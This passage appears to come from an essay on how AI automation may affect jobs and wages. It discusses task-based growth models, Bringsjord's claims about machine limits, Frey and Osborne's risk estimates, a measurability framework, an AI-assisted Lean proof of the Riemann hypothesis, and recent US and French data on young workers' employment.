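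In one of the resulting models, computers can do all the work on which growth depends. A person's work is then worth no more than the computing power needed to replace it. If that computing power costs $15 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $15 an hour unless customers want a human being. As computing power accumulates, labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. When machines also do the science, technical progress keeps pace with the growth of computing power and no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

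Growth in this model is exponential but never becomes infinite. Machines as capable as people at all important work would transform the distribution of income without producing a Singularity. So someone who agrees with the Bringsjords that belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith would still have reason to worry about who owns the computers.

The contrast between the 0.66 per cent estimate and this model can suggest that detailed analysis favours small effects and that large effects come from ignoring the details. A simple example suggests otherwise. A product takes ten steps, each needing an hour of labour, and the maker cannot skip any of them. A hundred hours of labour therefore yields 10 units. Now let machines take over the steps one at a time, at negligible cost, while the workers move to the steps that remain:

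- With one step automated, the same hundred hours yields about 11 units.
- With five steps automated, it yields 20.
- With eight, it yields 50.
- With nine, it yields 100.
- With all ten, output depends only on the number of machines, and the workers are no longer needed.

In this example, machines improve one step at a time, but output grows unevenly. The first step adds 11 per cent and the ninth doubles production. Wages can rise through the ninth step, because the workers' remaining task limits total output, and then collapse at the tenth. An economist who treated labour as a single quantity and estimated its elasticity of substitution from past data would get a low figure after nine steps and could conclude that workers were safe. Only a breakdown by task would show that one more invention would replace them. Detailed analysis is therefore compatible with large discontinuities, and in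 this case it is needed to predict one.

Economists dispute whether the last step is ever automated. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that these can provide well-paid work. The long historical record supports him about past machines. But each of those machines did a limited range of things, and people moved to work it could not learn. A machine that could learn new work as quickly as a person would break this pattern, and no such machine has existed.

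Jones makes a different exception, for mediocre AI, which he fears more than superintelligence. Mediocre AI could do harm by being barely good enough to replace people. If a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $29, the employer has a reason to switch. The worker loses $30 an hour and the employer saves only $1, too little to lower prices much or to create demand for other workers. A far better machine that cost $2 an hour would also displace the worker, but it would leave $28 to spend on something else.

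Penn Engineering's *How Might AI Shape the Future of Work* describes a model by Konrad Kording, a computer scientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, that tries to combine both sides' assumptions. It separates thinking work from physical work. If each needs the other, adding more intelligence eventually brings smaller and smaller gains because there isn't enough physical work to go with it. A better house design, for example, is of limited use while there is nobody to build it. If intelligence can readily replace physical work, for example by designing good robots, the gains continue for longer. Users can change the assumptions to see which ones produce a given forecast, which Kording says makes the disagreements between the two professions explicit.

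A count of automated tasks can also leave out what kind of tasks they are. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) propose a framework based on expertise, meant to cover everything from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour. Suppose a machine takes over the kneading from the baker in the earlier example, who still judges when the dough is ready. The job is now mostly its difficult part, so fewer people can do it, and those who can may earn more. If a sensor takes over the judging instead and the baker still kneads, almost anyone can do the job, and pay is likely to fall even if bakeries hire more people. Both machines might save the same number of hours, in which case Acemoglu's sum would be the same for each.

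## Which jobs machines can and cannot take

An economist who divides the economy into tasks needs a rule for deciding which ones machines can do. Selmer Bringsjord suggested one in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with the computer scientist Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. The entry came out a year after the chapter, and Alexander Bringsjord was not an author, so it is a guide to Selmer's views rather than a record of the chapter's argument.

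Barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote, AI will produce "artificial animals". People already train mules to work for them, they argued, so people will certainly use machines designed for work. They expected such machines to replace commercial drivers, cleaners, mail carriers, clerical workers, military scouts, surgeons and pilots. In their view, none of these jobs seems to require the attributes at the core of personhood, which would be the hardest to replicate in AI. They gave no dates and did not estimate how many people would lose their jobs.

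"The Singularity Business" applies Bringsjord's 1992 thesis, that machines can imitate persons but never be persons, to the labour market. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi (2017) called AI's displacement of human jobs an "economic singularity", as distinct from the technological one.

The list is a large concession, since surgeons and pilots are highly trained and well paid. But the rule leaves out dexterity. A cleaner has to handle unfamiliar objects in cluttered rooms, which is difficult for robots, although few philosophers would consider this skill central to personhood. The entry's example is a robot that cleans carpets, which is one task in a cleaner's job.

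### Reasons to keep a person

A job might stay with people because no machine can do it, because no machine will do it soon, or because customers want a person. A single machine that does the job would disprove the first claim. The second holds only for a limited time, and the third can remain true even if a machine does the job perfectly.

Selmer Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, relies mainly on the first. In a 2016 speaker biography, he claimed to have deduced from the armchair that the human mind will forever be superior to machines. He was more specific in *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, the 2022 Mind Matters interview in which he dismissed forecasts based on hardware speed. He named three things that people have and machines lack: consciousness, cognition and creativity. He said that a great novel or opera requires an understanding of what it feels like to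 be someone else, and that machines feel nothing.

His examples of cognition were more modest. He said that no machine could turn a given opening sentence into a coherent and fairly gripping 500-word story, or work out how many apples to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number and explain why. (The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine.) Language models now do both easily. This is a reason to be wary of Bringsjord's claims about what machines cannot do, though it doesn't show that a machine can write a great novel.

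Bringsjord was also less confident in the interview that machines would match human behaviour. He suspected that working out what a sentence means in any possible context is beyond computation, in which case machines might never pass a demanding Turing Test. For example, "the camera ate the mouse" makes sense if someone has just asked a cameraman whether he filmed a mouse running past. Even if Bringsjord is right about the general problem, nobody has shown that people can solve it either. A receptionist only needs to understand callers in the situations that come up, and can ask when something is unclear.

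The second ground is in the encyclopedia entry, where the authors wrote that AI will arguably progress much more slowly than most people expect. They did not use this to argue that any particular job is reserved for humans.

A machine's lack of consciousness does not by itself affect who gets hired. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu gave the reason in a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that machines are not conscious, so they cannot be malicious, so nobody need fear a malicious superintelligence. They replied that telling a beaten chess player that the winner isn't conscious does little good, and that it would do no more good for people whom a machine was killing. It likewise does little good for a driver who has lost a job to a machine.

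Consciousness could still matter to an employer in two ways. Good work might require it, as Bringsjord believes of opera, in which case a machine without it should produce worse work. He accepted a commercial test of this in the interview, saying that if a machine sent a publisher a blockbuster of literary fiction, it would "change everything economically". Customers might also want to deal with someone who has feelings, as a widow might want a grief counsellor who knows what loss is like. The counsellor would then keep the job even if a machine could give the same advice.

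Several economists, unlike Bringsjord, rely on customers' preferences. In the Economic Innovation Group interview *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek discusses jobs that firms could in theory have automated long ago but did not. In the accompanying notes, he expects such jobs to last long into the future, though the particular jobs may change. The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* uses coffee as an example. Many people now have an espresso machine at home, yet there are more baristas than ever, because cafés sell an experience as well as a drink.

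These examples show that a preference for people can support a large occupation, but customers have to pay for that preference. If a barista's coffee costs $4 and a vending machine's costs $3.50, a customer pays 50 cents extra for the barista. If the machine's price falls to $1, the barista costs $3 extra, and some customers will stop choosing the barista. Others may have become richer and not mind. The number of jobs that survive therefore depends on incomes and the price gap, and we can't learn either from the number of baristas.

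Society may also insist that people do certain jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute uses the term "moral limits" for tasks that might require human moral judgement. A legislature could reserve criminal sentencing for human judges, for example, even if a machine gave more consistent sentences. Judges would then keep that work for as long as the law stayed the same.

### Estimates of the jobs at risk

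The best-known estimate was already in circulation when the Bringsjords wrote. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They arrived at the figure as follows:

1. They and other machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations.
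2. They described each occupation with nine measures from a US government database. The measures covered three obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 judgements and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They classed every occupation above 70 per cent as high risk and added up the people who worked in them.

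The 47 per cent is therefore the share of workers in occupations above a threshold for automation risk, not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne asked what machines would be able to do, but not whether using them would be profitable, a question Acemoglu later took up.

Frey and Osborne's results partly agree with Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's list. Lorry drivers scored 79 per cent and general office clerks 96 per cent. But physicians and surgeons scored 0.4 per cent, among the lowest, because their work demands dexterity, originality and dealing with people. Frey and Osborne's three obstacles are more useful than personhood because an analyst can rate an occupation for finger dexterity without first deciding what a person is.

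The main criticism was that the third step treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They found that many people in "high-risk" occupations spend time advising customers or working with colleagues, which is harder to automate, and they put only 9 per cent of US jobs at high risk. However, they started from Frey and Osborne's ratings, so they corrected for differences in workers' tasks but did not independently test the judgement of what machines can do. A job below the high-risk threshold can also lose many of its hours.

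Accounting illustrates the difference between a task and a job. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation. According to The New York Times, the first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, appeared in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days, but the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. The comparison slightly favours the spreadsheet, because people had predicted unemployment for bookkeepers, and a rise in the number of accountants does not show what happened to bookkeepers.

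### Work whose results people can measure

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, draw the line elsewhere. In their view, machines can take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, however creative or prestigious it is. What then becomes scarce is the human time needed to check what the machines have done. Two costs, the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result, divide work into four zones:

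| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Translating a menu is in the first zone, since a bilingual waiter can check it in a minute. A ten-year investment plan could be in the second, because a machine can write one easily but nobody will know for years whether it was sound. Firms may use it anyway because their competitors use machine-written plans. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep work that involves setting goals, checking results and taking legal responsibility for them, as well as work that customers value for status or human connection.

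Research mathematics is a good test of these rules because their predictions for it differ. Bringsjord predicted that no machine would ever match well-trained human minds at the frontiers of mathematics and logic. Frey and Osborne's model gave mathematicians only about a 5 per cent probability of automation. By the measurability rule, proving theorems should be among the easier kinds of work to automate, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

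On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At a thousand lines a day, one person would need more than 46 years to type it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

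According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he guided the approach in their collaboration until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In the interview, Bringsjord challenged his opponents to show him AI making meaningful contributions to mathematics, even "symbiotically" with people, and said that this had never happened. It now has, with one of the most famous problems in the subject. He had argued that mathematics deals with infinite objects, which no finite algorithm can contain. But a proof about infinitely many numbers is itself a finite text. A computer could in principle find any proof in Lean by going through every possible text in order and checking each one, so the computability argument never put such proofs out of reach. The difficulty was finding one in a reasonable time. This proof does not refute Bringsjord's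 further point that mathematicians sometimes have to invent new axioms.

Selmer Bringsjord doubted that any machine would pass the "Lovelace test" at the frontiers of mathematics. This prediction is harder to assess. Under the test, which he devised with Bello and Ferrucci, a machine must produce something remarkable that does not derive from earlier work, without secret help from anyone. To establish that nobody helped, everyone who knows the system, including its designers, must swear that they have no idea how it produced the result.

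He could say that the proof fails the test because Alpöge guided it, which would be a reasonable objection under the second condition. He could also repeat his claim from the interview that engineers know what is inside a trained system because they set up the learning and chose the data. That reply is weaker, because knowing how they trained a system is different from knowing how it found a particular proof. It would also disqualify every language model, whatever the model proved.

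The measurability rule does better on this case than either personhood or creative intelligence, but it was easier to get right because Catalini and colleagues published in February 2026, when AI was already doing serious mathematics, whereas Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013. The rule also risks being circular. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI itself turns more and more of the world into data, so the measurable part of the economy keeps growing. If analysts call a task measurable only after a machine has learned it, the rule can never be wrong. To test it, someone would have to rate tasks in advance and wait to see which ones machines learn.

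The proof also complicates the claim that human attention limits verification. A computer can check its 17 million lines, so nobody needs to read them. An expert still has to confirm that the short formal statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less time. Few other occupations have anything like Lean, so a lawyer's advice or a nurse's judgement can't be checked this way.

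Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians also choose problems, teach, and explain results so that others can use them. If machines make proofs easier to produce, universities might want fewer mathematicians or more.

### Employment since 2022

The most closely watched US research on AI and hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. They also compared occupations within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations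 had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it.

By August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the same researchers put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. This figure is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be 19 per cent if exposed employment fell from 100 to 81 while the comparison group stayed at 100, but also if exposed employment stayed at 100 and the comparison group grew to about 123. The researchers also rule out widespread displacement in their title.

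The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. The two findings are compatible. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 40 young people a year on permanent contracts and cuts that by a quarter, it hires ten fewer, or 1 per cent of its headcount, and can replace them with temporary staff or older recruits.

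Neither comparison proves that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, had hired heavily during the pandemic. The comparison within firms partly addresses this problem, but a firm short of cash may cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI. The US and French results at least agree in direction, although the two countries have very different employment law.

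Personhood is also a poor guide to who is displaced first. Software development is one of the most exposed occupations, and in the 2025 data employment among the youngest developers had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. In their 2012 paper on fideism, the Bringsjords and Bello used a beginner's programming exercise as their example of what no machine could do. Surgeons and cleaners, both on Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's list, do physical work that a language model cannot do alone.

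Catalini and colleagues suggest that the young might suffer first because juniors do much of the routine work that machines can now do. Juniors also learn from that work, so if firms stop hiring them, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check machines' work later, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Experienced staff are at risk too, because they can earn money by recording what they know as training data for the systems that replace them. Autor and Thompson think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive, but a firm that stops training juniors is betting that it won't need many experts in 15 years. If it is wrong, it won't be able to hire them quickly.
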